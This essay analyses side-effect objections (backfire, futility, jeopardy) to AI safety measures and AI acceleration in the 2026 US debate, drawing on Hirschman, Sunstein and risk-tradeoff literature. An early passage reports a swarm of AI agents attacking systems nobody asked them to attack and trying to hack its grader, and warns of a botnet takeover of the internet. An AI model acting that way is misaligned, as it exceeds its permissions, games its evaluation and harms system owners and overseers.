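# Will it backfire? Judging side-effect objections to AI safety measures and to AI acceleration

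## The three kinds of side-effect objection and how they appear in the AI dispute

A side-effect objection is an objection to a measure's unintended consequences rather than its aim. Someone who wants cheaper housing, for example, may still oppose rent control because they expect landlords to let fewer flats. Such objections are common in the dispute over how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence. Opponents of AI regulation often say that it will give China the lead in AI or shield the largest firms from competition. Opponents of faster development say that racing makes AI more dangerous.

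Both sides made their case in public in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to improve the capabilities of their models more slowly. His first reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. They had been doing a growing part of that work since about that summer, and Amodei feared that the process could advance faster than people could understand or control it. His second reason was an incident involving his competitor OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that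 in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He proposed three steps. First, companies building the most capable general-purpose models would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

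Three other company heads voiced support the same day, though not all for the same thing. *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX said on social media that they agreed with Amodei's concerns. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until at least 2027 for safety reasons. According to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026), OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities, which is more a request for legislation than a promise of restraint. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reported that Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, all supported a coordinated industry slowdown.

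President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, replied on Sunday. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson said on CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress rushed into regulating AI, "we will lose the race to China". But he did not reject rules altogether. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him as saying "It's got to be done right", and he wanted company leaders to meet lawmakers and work out a balance.

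On Monday Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI, and that regulation could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as Schwartz (2026) reported in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them and end up benefiting from them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He added that their motives were hardly altruistic, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims.

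Only some of these remarks are side-effect objections. When Trump says that his critics are "bringing up things that won't happen", he is denying the problem, and if he is right, a slowdown has no benefit for a side effect to undo. Sacks's point about liability concerns motive, and a company can have selfish reasons for doing something sensible. The remarks about China, bankruptcy and capture are side-effect objections, because they predict consequences that could all happen even if Amodei is right about the danger.

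### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

In a historical survey, the economist Albert Hirschman sorted objections to reform into three kinds, and his names for them are widely used. Perversity, or backfire, is the claim that a measure will worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. Futility is the claim that the measure will leave the problem essentially unchanged. Jeopardy is the claim that it will damage something else people value, such as growth, liberty or national security.

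Perversity and futility differ in how much of a rule's direct benefit the side effects undo. Suppose that a rule would by itself prevent 100 accidents a year, but people's reactions to it cause 30 new ones. The side effects then undo 30% of the direct benefit, so the offset fraction, *f*, is 0.3. With a direct benefit of *B*, the net benefit is *B*(1 − *f*), which here is 70 accidents prevented. If the reactions cause 100 accidents, *f* is 1 and the rule is futile. If they cause 130, *f* is 1.3 and the rule backfires, leaving 30 more accidents than with no rule at all. An objector who proves that a side effect exists has shown only that *f* is above zero, not that it exceeds 1. Jeopardy can't be measured on this scale because the loss is of another kind, such as jobs or military advantage, and somebody has to decide how much of it an avoided accident is worth.

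Trump raised a perversity objection to AI safety measures on the Sunday. He said that winning the contest with China would itself help to address the technology's risks, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He didn't explain how, but presumably he meant that if America slows down, China will take the lead, and the most powerful systems will end up with a government that will manage them worse. Amodei believes something similar. In the essay where he asks for a slower pace, he also writes that refusing to build AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

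Amodei's views on a pause show that a futility objection can stop applying as AI develops. People were already calling for a pause in 2023, and he thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because nobody could have used the time and the problem would have been about where it was afterwards. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception, so he compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system's aims match what its developers intend) to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks a slowdown would be useful because current models give researchers so much to study, and he believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

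Jeopardy is the familiar kind of side-effect objection. At an international AI summit in February 2025, Vance said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Fox News, *Trump aims to reshape global economy with historic new tariffs*). This objection does not depend on whether regulation would make AI safer. Trump's prediction of bankruptcy and his warning to Americans not to "kill the Golden Goose", his name for AI data centers, have the same form.

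All three objections can also be made against acceleration, meaning policy or company action intended to make AI capabilities advance or spread faster. Amodei's perversity argument is that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, which makes the risks more acute. If part of the case for racing is that the winner can deal with the dangers, a race that increases those dangers defeats the purpose. He sees a version of this problem at his own company, Anthropic, whose strategy has been to build frontier models carefully and draw competitors towards its safety practices by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

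The futility argument against acceleration is that it would not widen America's lead over China. If Chinese companies learn from each American advance and match it soon afterwards, faster American research also speeds up Chinese research, and the gap between the two countries, whose size is disputed, stays the same.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, raised a jeopardy objection when Trump called for a single federal standard to replace the states' own AI rules. He said overriding the states would be a "subsidy to Big Tech" and would stop them from protecting children against predatory applications and from guarding power and water supplies against data centers. He was defending the states' power to protect their residents, and his objection can be judged without deciding whether a single standard would speed up AI.

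The argument that China will win is ambiguous because it can be any of the three objections. It is a perversity objection if the claim is that Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, so an American slowdown could increase the total danger. It is a futility objection if the claim is that they would build the same systems at about the same time anyway, so a slowdown would change nothing. It is a jeopardy objection if the fear is that America will lose military or economic power, which is probably the best reading of Johnson, who called losing the race "a threat to every single American". The first requires evidence about how Chinese laboratories handle safety, the second about how quickly they would catch up, and the third about what the lead is worth.

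### What the measures involve

People on both sides also tend to speak of "slowing down" or "guardrails" as if these were one policy, though at least five are under discussion.

- Regulation consists of binding rules that a government enforces. Amodei's November outline for a law includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The first two need not slow anybody down much.
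- A pause is a temporary halt to some AI training or deployment, by one company, one country or many. Some proposals go well beyond that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, want a global ban on advanced AI, under a treaty with no end date.
- Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed without stopping it.
- A public warning restricts nothing by itself and works only through what listeners do next. In the days before Amodei's essay Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and issued a warning about world-ending consequences that spread widely. More than 1,000 AI researchers had also signed a statement in favor of a coordinated slowdown.
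- Acceleration covers any push for more speed, from building data centers to sweeping away state laws.

An objection to one safety measure may not apply to another. Critics of pauses worry about overhang, the hardware or know-how that accumulates during a restriction and that companies could apply all at once when it ends. This worry has little to do with audits. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued that regulation favors the big laboratories because they can afford the safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff, so rules written with their help could protect them from competitors. A company that voluntarily slows its own research gets no such protection and may well fall behind.

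The measure also varies with who adopts it. Sacks told companies acting alone to "go ahead" and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei's second step is a plan for acting together, and he says some forms of coordination need the government's support.

### A mutual pause answered as if it were unilateral

*Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, presents one mismatch of this kind as a comic dialogue. A Supporter proposes that America negotiate a mutual pause with China, with transparency and enforcement on both sides. The Opponent replies that America can't pause unilaterally, because China would destroy it. The Supporter explains that the pause would be mutual, and the Opponent repeats the objection at greater length until somebody cuts his microphone.

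Between the jokes, the Supporter keeps offering the Opponent better objections and answering them. One is that China might refuse to sign. The Supporter grants that this is possible, but points to fairly successful low-level talks with Chinese scientists and argues that the country that is behind has more reason to want a pause. China might also sign and cheat, so he wants each side to monitor the other's data centers, using methods he thinks would be less intrusive than past nuclear monitoring. Another objection is that a pause would mean losing the benefits of AI. The Supporter suggests agreeing in advance on a red line that would trigger the pause and green lines for ending it, though he admits that such a scheme could slide into something more extreme. If the Opponent fears losing the chatbots people already use, the Supporter answers that a pause on training new models would leave them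 running.

To show that the Opponent has the wrong target, Alexander quotes people who want a pause. The activist group PauseAI asks for an international treaty and says that China must sign it. Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests for a pause, describes company leaders agreeing to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. The dialogue is satire by a writer who plainly sympathizes with the Supporter. Three quotations can't prove that nobody wants a unilateral pause, but Alexander says "almost nobody" and challenges opponents to name the people they have in mind.

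The September exchange was less lopsided than the dialogue. Johnson was talking about an emergency moratorium from Congress, which would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so his objection fits that measure. But Amodei had proposed pacing, not a moratorium. He had said explicitly that training would continue, and had put coordination with authoritarian governments in his third step. The question about China does arise with his second step, since limits on pace among companies in democratic countries would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. He maintains that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and in November he paired it with "holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on technology sales to China.

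### How a slowdown could do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, is an awkward figure for both camps. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". He takes the catastrophic risk seriously but disputes the idea that the world is safe without AI. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and a superintelligent AI that worked as intended might prevent many future deaths. He compares the situation to severe heart disease, where the patient may die during an operation but will certainly die a little later without one. It can be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient may die in the meantime.

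This harm comes from delay itself, so it would arise even under a perfectly enforced global pause, without any rival or badly drafted law. It also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive in the paper, and he says that existential risk becomes a central concern when future generations are included.

Most of the September objections instead concern the behavior of those the measure doesn't bind. American companies would stop or slow down, Chinese ones would carry on, and the activity would move to them. Other objections concern the firms the measure does bind. Trump expects it to ruin them, while Vance and Luria expect it to protect the largest from competition. These two predictions can't both be true of the same firms under the same rule. Investors' first reaction was mixed, with shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers falling more than 3%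 on the Monday after the essay while Meta and Alphabet rose.

Other objections concern what happens to a measure over time. A pause may prove hard to end, as Alexander's Supporter partly admits. The months it gains may also be wasted. That was Amodei's complaint about 2023, and it is why he now insists that companies "use the time" well.

Slowing down could also have good side effects, as some of the critics acknowledge. Bostrom accepts that delay may leave time for alignment research and other precautions that lower the chance of catastrophe. In his timing model, the best course is often to advance quickly to the threshold and then pause briefly before full deployment. Amodei adds that slowing down could also give the public time to deliberate about how it wants to use the technology.

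### Who holds which position

The camps do not divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. Amodei wants pacing and a law to support it, but in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". PauseAI and Yudkowsky want an international halt. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that former vice president Kamala Harris has called for federal oversight and international agreements, and Barack Obama for a public say in the decisions. It also reports that China promotes cooperation and rejects talk of a contest that others must stop it from winning. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who criticizes data-center expansion, says in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) that she wants guardrails and also wants China to lose the race.

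Dave Karpf shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom but distrusts him as the person raising it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf writes that a handful of unencumbered companies racing for market share is a recipe for the worst outcomes. Anthropic, however, was then winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself.

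The administration chose something close to self-policing. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

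Within days Trump also turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A mutual pause requires both governments to be willing to negotiate one, so while the US government refuses, the only slowdown Americans can carry out is the unilateral kind that the Opponent in Alexander's dialogue keeps attacking.

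## What the repetition of an argument does and does not show

The claim that a well-meant measure will backfire is much older than the dispute about AI. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, traced it through two centuries of Western politics. He started from the sociologist T. H. Marshall's account of modern citizenship as growing in stages, with civil rights coming in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and the welfare state in the twentieth. Marshall saw this as fairly steady progress, but Hirschman noticed that each advance had provoked a fierce reaction, and that its opponents kept arguing that it would backfire.

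### Two centuries of the same objection

In 1790 the British politician Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution, which promised liberty, would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". After the Terror and Napoleon, others generalized his prediction into a law of history. The German political economist Adam Müller, for example, held that people who break their chains without religion sink into deeper slavery.

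A century later, as more men gained the vote, Gustave Le Bon published a best-selling book on the psychology of crowds. He thought crowds could not reason, and that democracies would turn into bureaucracies through the laws they passed to protect liberty and equality. He cited the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who believed ignorant legislators had "continually increased human suffering in their endeavours to mitigate it".

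Critics of England's Poor Laws said that relief encouraged idleness and so produced the poverty it was meant to ease. In 1834 Parliament acted on this objection by making the workhouse the only form of help, on terms harsh enough to deter people from asking. The new system caused riots, Charles Dickens attacked it in *Oliver Twist*, and the objection fell out of favor for a long time. By 1984 the objection was back in the United States, where Charles Murray wrote of welfare: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

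Hirschman apologized for the monotony of this account, but he used the repetition as evidence. He explained it by noting that opponents of reform usually live among people who share the reform's aims. A politician who can't attack help for the poor can still say that it will make them poorer. The argument also flatters the person making it, who appears to see what naive reformers have missed.

He concluded, with equal emphasis, that opponents of reform appeal to perverse effects very often and that such effects are much rarer than these people claim. His survey supports the first conclusion, and he gave several reasons for the second. Some side effects are welcome, and some measures have hardly any. For example, people are unlikely to gouge out their eyes to qualify for a disability pension. When a side effect works against a measure, it usually undoes only part of the benefit. And governments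 mostly make policy in small, repeated steps, so they have a good chance of noticing and correcting a measure that is starting to backfire.

That last reason is weaker for things nobody has tried. A government that pauses frontier AI training for the first time has little experience to help it correct mistakes, and so do companies that let AI systems build their successors.

Hirschman once checked a case himself. In 1936 Colombia passed Law 200, a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts said it had instead led landowners to evict their tenants. Conservatives and radicals both repeated this so automatically that he became suspicious. He went through the historical record and concluded that they had defamed the law, which had done considerable good.

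In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the 1991 book that grew out of the lecture, Hirschman wanted his survey "to establish some presumption" that the standard arguments are often faulty (quoted in Sunstein 2022, *The rhetoric of reaction redux*). But he granted that repetition "is no proof" that an argument is wrong in a particular instance, as Driver (2014) points out in *Reactionary Rhetoric and Liberal Legal Academia*.

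Repetition did not prove Burke's argument wrong. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observes that Burke turned out to be right in the short term. Dunn also thinks that Hirschman misclassified him, because Burke mainly feared that rebuilding the whole state would destroy rights the French already had, which is closer to a jeopardy objection.

Driver adds a case in which the objectors were wrong. In 1964 the US Congress was about to ban hotels and restaurants from turning away Black customers. Senator Barry Goldwater, who said he opposed segregation, warned that enforcement would require a police state. William Rehnquist, a future chief justice, said that a similar ordinance in Phoenix could not remove the real indignity, which came from the proprietor's state of mind. The law professor Robert Bork predicted that the federal law would worsen race relations and be impossible to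 enforce. No police state followed, and within about seven years little opposition to the law remained in mainstream politics.

### The reformers' own list

Reformers have stock arguments too, and Hirschman set out three in a later essay for The American Prospect. They answer the charge of perversity by saying that disaster is coming and any action is better than none, and the charge of futility by saying that history is on their side. When somebody warns that a reform will endanger an earlier achievement, they reply that all good reforms reinforce each other.

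He thought the claim of imminent disaster was the easiest to give up. Western governments had used it for decades to win support for foreign aid, arguing that poor countries would otherwise fall to the Soviet Union, and it had gone stale. But such warnings are sometimes true. A reviewer of his book in the conservative magazine Chronicles gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who neglected land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan.

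Both camps in the AI dispute use these arguments. Amodei warns of imminent danger from swarms of AI agents, and Johnson warns of imminent danger from losing the race to China. Both camps also tend to assume that good things go together. Amodei maintains that America would not lose its lead under coordinated pacing, while Trump suggests that winning the race will help with the risks. Any of these claims may be correct, but we can't tell from the form of the argument.

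Hirschman advised reformers to look for the real dangers in their own proposals, since their opponents certainly would, but he also warned them against overdoing it. When American officials considered deducting child support directly from absent fathers' wages, someone circulated a memorandum listing every bad reaction its writer could imagine: fathers might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new name. Hirschman commented that you can tell very little from imagining such reactions about how common they will be. A reformer who tries to rule out every one will never do anything, and doing nothing also has risks. In practice, he advises weighing the risks of acting and of not acting by the same standard, without assuming that either is safe.

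### When repetition lowers an argument's value

Whether repetition should make anyone trust an argument less depends on how often people make it when it is false compared with when it is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of every 100 proposed reforms would backfire. Opponents predict that a reform will backfire in 90% of the cases where it would and 90% of the cases where it wouldn't. They therefore object to 9 of the 10 reforms that would backfire and 81 of the 90 that wouldn't. Of the 90 reforms they object to, 9 would backfire, which is 10%, the same share a listener would have expected before anybody objected.

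Now suppose that the opponents object to only 10% of the harmless reforms. They still object to 9 of the 10 harmful ones, but they raise only 9 false objections. Half of the reforms they object to will backfire, so a listener who hears the objection should raise the estimated chance of backfire from 10% to 50%.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in its odds form reads:

odds of backfire after the objection = odds before × (chance of the objection if the reform would backfire ÷ chance of the objection if it would not)

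The prior odds are 1 to 9 in both cases. We multiply them by 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 if the opponents are indiscriminate, and by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 if they are selective.

An objection that people raise against every reform is no evidence for or against any particular one. If the chance of backfire was 10% before someone raised the objection, it is still 10% afterward. A listener who lowers the estimate to 2% because they are tired of hearing the objection is making a mistake. Hearing it should lower the estimate only if people raise it more often against harmless reforms than against harmful ones, which would be odd.

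So Hirschman's presumption can't rest on repetition alone and depends on his other claim, that backfire is rare. He supported that claim with reasons and a few examples but no count, and a count may not exist. In *Redistributing Risk*, a 1985 article on how safety rules move risk around, Whipple admitted that "no one knows how prevalent such cases are", though he thought that many if not most safety measures work without conspicuous side effects of this kind.

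A long list of uses also doesn't show that people make an argument indiscriminately. People constantly repeat that drunk driving kills because it's true. To tell whether objectors use an argument indiscriminately, one would need to know which reforms they let pass, and Hirschman collected only objections. The calculation also covers only objections made without evidence. If an objector brings a measurement, somebody has to judge it, however stale the conclusion sounds.

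### Sunstein and the critics of nudges

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, has used Hirschman's list to defend nudges, which he and the economist Richard Thaler had advocated. Nudges steer people without forbidding anything or changing prices much. Examples are reminders, warning labels and automatic enrollment in a pension plan that workers are free to leave. In his 2022 article, Sunstein complained that critics of nudges were reciting perversity, futility and jeopardy with little evidence.

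One paper Sunstein criticizes, by the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, argues that nudges usually have small effects and that attention to individual behavior draws support away from bigger reforms such as taxes and regulation. Sunstein calls the second claim an argument from distraction, in which a modest reform does harm by taking the place of an ambitious one. He accepts that this could happen, but the evidence came largely from surveys, in which people may be less keen on a carbon tax when they are also offered a nudge. He doubts that any country has gone without a carbon tax for that reason. He points out that the United States passed far-reaching climate legislation in 2022, and that many people who worked for it also favored climate nudges.

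He also points out that critics often call a measure futile when its effect is small compared with the whole problem. Smoking kills roughly 480,000 people a year in the United States, so a campaign that prevented 1,000 of those deaths would reduce the total by about 0.2%. At the value of $10 million per life that Sunstein uses, it would still be worth $10 billion a year. Whether the campaign is good policy depends on what it costs and has little to do with the size of the remaining problem.

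In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended*, Chater and Loewenstein (2022) replied that pointing out that a solution fails or backfires "is not reactionary when it is true". They said their evidence that nudges have small effects came from analyses that pool many trials, not from Hirschman's list. They also found it strange to be called reactionaries when they were asking for larger reforms. They argued that the list lacks a fourth strategy, blaming the individual. Their example is the oil company BP, which directed attention to its customers' habits by promoting the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

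The two sides are closer on the size of the effects than they sound, because Sunstein accepts that many nudges do little and that a few backfire. They disagree mainly about distraction, and there his argument is stronger. A survey can show that people's stated preferences shift, but it can't show that a parliament would otherwise have passed a law. Likewise, anyone who says that the voluntary accord Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 will prevent a binding law would have to show that such a law was likely without the accord.

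### Risk versus risk

John Graham and Jonathan Wiener tried to make side-effect objections more systematic. In *Risk vs. Risk*, a book they edited in 1995, they asked regulators to compare the target risk, which a measure is meant to reduce, with the countervailing risks it creates. They sorted the countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

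| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset: after a ban on one sweetener as a carcinogen, people switch to another that researchers have also linked to cancer | Risk transfer: recycling lead batteries exposes smelter workers and their neighbors to lead |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution: a chemical protects children's pajamas from fire but may give the children cancer | Risk transformation: fuel-economy rules cut pollution but lead to smaller cars, which are less safe in a crash |

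Offsets and transfers involve the same harm that the measure was meant to reduce, so a large enough one makes the measure backfire. Substitutions and transformations involve a different harm, so an objection that points to one is a jeopardy objection.

This kind of analysis doesn't always count against the measure. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, describes a chapter on eating more fish. Fish can contain toxic chemicals that cause cancer, but the added risk is tiny compared with the reduction in heart disease from a diet with less fat. In the chapter on drinking water, the analysis did count against the measure, which was to use less chlorine. That would mean fewer cancers, but the increase in waterborne disease would probably outweigh this benefit.

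In their 2002 article *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, the lawyers Rascoff and Revesz objected that risk tradeoff analysis covers harmful side effects but leaves out beneficial ones. They gave many examples. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, meant to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Artificial wetlands that cities built to treat wastewater also provided habitats for wildlife. Even thalidomide, which manufacturers withdrew in 1961 because it caused birth defects, was approved in the US in 1998 to treat a complication of leprosy.

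They explain the omission partly by the method's history. It developed in the United States during two periods of hostility to regulation, around Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the Republican victory in Congress in 1994, when its users were mainly looking for reasons to regulate less. It later won support across the political spectrum, but by then counting only harms had become a habit.

Graham and Wiener had briefly considered beneficial side effects and argued that they are rarer than harmful ones. They said organized groups press regulators to move risks onto people who have no say in the decision. No comparable pressure leads regulators to create accidental benefits, and officials may even trim a benefit that lacks political support. Rascoff and Revesz answered that this argument covers only harms that fall on different people, which are half the categories in Graham and Wiener's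 table. They added that a group lobbying for a rule has good reason to prefer one that benefits other people too, since those people can become allies. And many benefits can't be trimmed. For example, a regulator who limits sulfur dioxide from power plants can't easily stop greenhouse gases from falling too.

This is a good reply to the theory, but it doesn't show that helpful and harmful side effects are equally common, because nobody in the exchange counted them. So an analyst has to look for both in each case, and an offset fraction calculated from the harms alone will make a measure look worse than it is.

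In one of their legal cases, a regulator measured the side effect. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limits on ground-level ozone, opponents argued that less ozone would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, because ozone screens out ultraviolet light. The mechanism is real, but the agency refused to consider it until an appeals court told it to. In 2001 the agency reported that the extra harm was negligible beside the health benefits of cleaner air, although two economists disputed its use of the evidence.

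### The marks of a stock argument

A bare claim that a measure will backfire takes no effort to make, so people can make it against good and bad measures alike. Details are harder to supply when the claim is false, so the main sign of a stock argument is that it lacks them.

The most obvious thing to look for in an objection is a mechanism, meaning an account of who will respond to the measure and how. For example, economists who say that a price cap on bread can raise its average price explain that some flour goes to other products and some bread goes to the black market. A skeptic can check both steps. By contrast, the computer modeler Jay Forrester warned in 1971 that social systems are too complicated for the human mind to interpret, a reason that applies equally to every program.

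An objection needs to estimate the size of a side effect as well as explain how it could happen, as the memorandum on child support shows. Sunstein describes a better objection, which the law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes made to automatic pension enrollment. More workers join, but many stay at the low default contribution of 3% of pay, so total savings may fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a workforce would have chosen to save 8% and the rest nothing, an average of 4%. If automatic enrollment gets 90% of them to save 3%, the average drops to 2.7%. The objection is specific enough that supporters of automatic enrollment could use it to improve the policy. In this example, a default of 5% with the same participation would bring the average to 4.5%.

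Someone who makes the objection should also be able to say what would prove it wrong. In 1964, Bork expected racial conflict if officials enforced the civil rights law and contempt for the law if they didn't, so little could have proved him wrong. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg made a more testable claim when he argued that the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation achieved almost nothing by itself. He reported that ten years later only 1.2% of Black schoolchildren in the South attended school with white children. A much higher figure would have proved him wrong. In the AI dispute, someone who says that a slowdown is pointless because China will catch up could make that claim more testable by giving a date by which they expect it to happen.

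Another warning sign is a critic who calls a measure harmful, drops that claim for lack of evidence when challenged, and then calls the measure useless while keeping the same conclusion. Hirschman noted that the two claims are hard to hold together, since a measure that changes nothing can't also make things worse. He also noted that the two claims usually come from different critics. Someone may still honestly think that a measure will probably do nothing but might do harm. Chater and Loewenstein made both claims about nudges without contradiction, because one was about the nudges' direct effects and the other about politics.

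Last, people often apply a stock argument to one side only. If meddling with complex systems backfires, that should worry someone who wants to speed AI up at least as much as someone who wants to regulate it. An advocate of a pause who expects racing to have terrible unforeseen consequences should likewise expect a pause to have some. Even people who know Hirschman's list can apply these arguments selectively. Driver quotes Sunstein warning in 1991 that judges "may well undermine the very causes" they try to help, and finds similar claims throughout the work of liberal law professors. Sunstein may still be right about judges, but the example suggests that he should hold his own objections to the standard he set for critics of nudges.

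### What a motive can and cannot settle

Psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they would like to be true, and Sunstein thinks this explains much of the appeal of perversity and futility arguments. He has a stake too, having spent years promoting nudges, but neither his motives nor those of the people he criticizes settle who is right.

In terms of Bayes' theorem, a motive raises the chance that somebody will make a claim even if it is false. A manufacturer that would lose money under a new rule will probably call the rule harmful whatever the facts are, so its objection is weak evidence. But the motive has no effect on whether the rule is harmful, or on any data the manufacturer produces. Sunstein warns against assuming that a rule is good because companies oppose it or bad because they support it, since companies sometimes oppose bad rules and sometimes support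 good ones.

People's motives can also make their changes of mind less reliable as evidence. Bork and Rehnquist both later renounced their opposition to the civil rights laws, but they did so while senators were deciding whether to confirm them to high office. Their retractions are therefore weak evidence that they had been wrong, and what happened in the hotels and restaurants is much better evidence.

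The accusation that AI companies warn of danger out of self-interest should be treated the same way. Sacks may be right that the companies fear liability claims, and that is a good reason not to take their word for what their unreleased models can do. The outside evaluators Amodei has promised to admit could test those models without judging his motives.

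## How much of a policy's benefit is undone when people adapt

Most side-effect objections start from the true observation that people change what they do when a rule changes their situation, as drivers, drug users, landowners and AI companies all do. Economists have tried to measure how much of a policy's benefit these changes undo in several well-known cases, and their estimates range from almost none of it to more than all of it.

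### Adding up several side effects

A measure's net effect is its direct effect × (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the direct effect that side effects offset. If there are several side effects, *f* is the sum of their shares.

Suppose a rule would by itself prevent 100 accidents a year, but critics correctly point to three side effects. Some people switch to a product the rule doesn't cover, which causes 30 accidents. Others take more risks because they feel protected, which causes 20. A few firms start hiding faults they used to report, which causes 10. The fraction of the benefit undone, *f*, is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the rule still prevents a net 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 accidents a year.

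The shares add up like this only if each is a share of the original benefit and no accident is counted twice. If each side effect instead removes a share of what the others leave, 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 of the benefit survives, which is about 50 accidents prevented instead of 40.

Usually nobody knows exactly how large the side effects are. If each of the three is equally likely to be absent or twice as large as estimated, the rule still prevents 40 accidents on average. If they are also independent, there is a one in eight chance that all three are large, in which case they cause 120 accidents and the rule backfires. But they may all depend on the same thing, such as how determined people are to get around the rule, and then they are either all large or all absent. In that case the rule prevents 100 accidents half the time and adds 20 the other half. The average is the same, but the chance of backfiring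 rises from 12.5% to 50%. That increase matters little if a government can repeal the rule after a bad year, but it matters a great deal if the harm is permanent.

Side effects can also grow with the direct effect, since a strict rule gives people more reason to evade it. Suppose a rule is equally likely to be weak, preventing 50 accidents with an *f* of 0.2, or strong, preventing 150 with an *f* of 1. The net number of accidents prevented is then either 40 or 0, an average of 20. Multiplying the average direct effect (100) by the average share that survives (0.4) would give 40, twice the right answer.

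Helpful side effects are subtracted from *f*. If the original rule also leads firms to train their staff better, and the better training prevents another 15 accidents, *f* falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the rule prevents 55 accidents overall. If the helpful side effects outweigh the harmful ones, *f* is negative and the rule does more good than its supporters promised.

The offset also matters for jeopardy objections, which weigh a policy's benefit against a different kind of loss. Suppose the rule costs $60 million a year in lost output. If it would prevent 100 accidents a year without side effects, it is worthwhile only if avoiding an accident is worth more than $600,000. If side effects reduce the number prevented to 40, that threshold rises to $1.5 million. It is hard to put a dollar value on road deaths, and harder still to put one on a month of America's lead over China, for which there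 is no agreed figure.

### Seat belts

The classic claim of a complete offset concerns cars. US law had required carmakers to install various safety devices, and engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, and that this canceled practically the entire gain. His data suggested that fewer people were dying inside cars, but that more pedestrians were dying and there were more nonfatal accidents. That puts *f* at about 1 for deaths, which is futility, but he didn't find that the devices killed more people than they saved.

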